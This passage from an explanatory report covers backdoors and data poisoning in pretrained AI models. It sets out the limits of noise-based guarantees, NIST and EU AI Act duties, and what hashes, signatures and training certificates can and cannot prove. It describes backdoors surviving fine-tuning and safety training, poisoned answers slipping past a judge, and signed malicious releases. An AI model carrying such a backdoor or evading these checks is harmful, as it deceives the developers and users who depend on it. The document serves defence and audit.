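Suppose ε is 1, which is fairly strict, and the model would make the attacker's chosen mistake 1% of the time anyway. Three poisoned examples can raise that to at most about 20%. With five, the number Zhu and colleagues used in Convex Polytope, the formula gives 148%, which is no limit because the rate can't exceed 100%. The added noise may still weaken an attack in practice, but the developer can't rely on it. The guarantee also doesn't cover weights that were already harmful before fine-tuning began.

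An audit that relies on ordinary accuracy tests will miss backdoors, and scanners also miss some. Auditors could more easily check whether the developer knows where the pretrained model came from, but OWASP's entry does not include this check among its measures.

### NIST and the EU AI Act

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on AI is voluntary guidance, but it describes this problem more accurately than OWASP's entry. It warns that attackers can offer malicious pretrained models and that a backdoor may persist through fine-tuning or safety training. It says ordinary software checks are useful but not sufficient, and calls for new ways to find harmful behaviour in the weights. It also recommends treating a model as an untrusted component and designing the rest of the system to limit the damage its outputs can do, which a developer can do without knowing whether the model has a backdoor.

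Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, only systems classified as high-risk must resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, adversarial examples and tampering with "pre-trained components used in training". The article covers all three positions an attacker can take, but it does not specify a test or an acceptable attack success rate.

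The duty falls on the provider of the finished system, who is usually the developer, even if someone else planted the backdoor. The Act generally requires component suppliers to agree in writing to give the provider the information it needs. It exempts suppliers who release components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A developer who downloads a free image encoder may therefore have to comply without help from its maker.

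Many systems in this field fall outside Article 15. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes some hiring software and face recognition that identifies people at a distance, but it excludes systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be. The face verification system in OWASP's example would probably not be on the list, and neither would an ordinary programming assistant.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. The later date would probably apply to a skin cancer app like the one Huang and Chen fooled, if it counts as such a device.

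### What signatures and records of origin can prove

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one weight produces a different code. If a developer's copy has the same hash as the original, the two files are the same for all practical purposes. A digital signature adds evidence of who released the file, and a record of origin lists the models, data and software used to make it. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, stresses that none of these shows how the model behaves. A dishonest source can supply a matching hash along with its model.

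| Situation | Can a hash or signature help? |
|---|---|
| Someone alters the weights after release | Yes, if the developer has the original hash from a trusted source |
| A look-alike account offers a tampered copy | Yes, if the developer checks for the real maker's signature |
| The maker planted the backdoor | No, because the signature is genuine |
| An honest maker trained on poisoned web pages | No, because the maker signs the model without knowing |
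| An attacker alters the inputs to a genuine model | No, because nobody has changed the model |

A valid signature doesn't prove that the apparent publisher approved the release. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes how the Miasma worm spread through ordinary software packages in June 2026. The attackers took over publishing credentials and released malicious versions of 32 packages with valid signatures of origin. Attackers could release a malicious model in the same way.

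A stronger record would prove which data and code produced the weights. Huynh and Hardouin point out that a developer can't normally check this by repeating the training, because large models cost too much to train and small differences in hardware and software change the result. They proposed creating a cryptographic certificate during training instead. This could expose an edit made after training, like PoisonGPT's. It wouldn't show that the data was harmless, and poisoned data can be hard to spot. In Phantom Transfer, even a judge that knew about the attack found very few of the poisoned answers.

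After someone discovers a bad model, developers can still use records of origin to find every product built on it. But if those records are published, an attacker who wants to fool a product with altered inputs can also use them to learn which public model to practise on.
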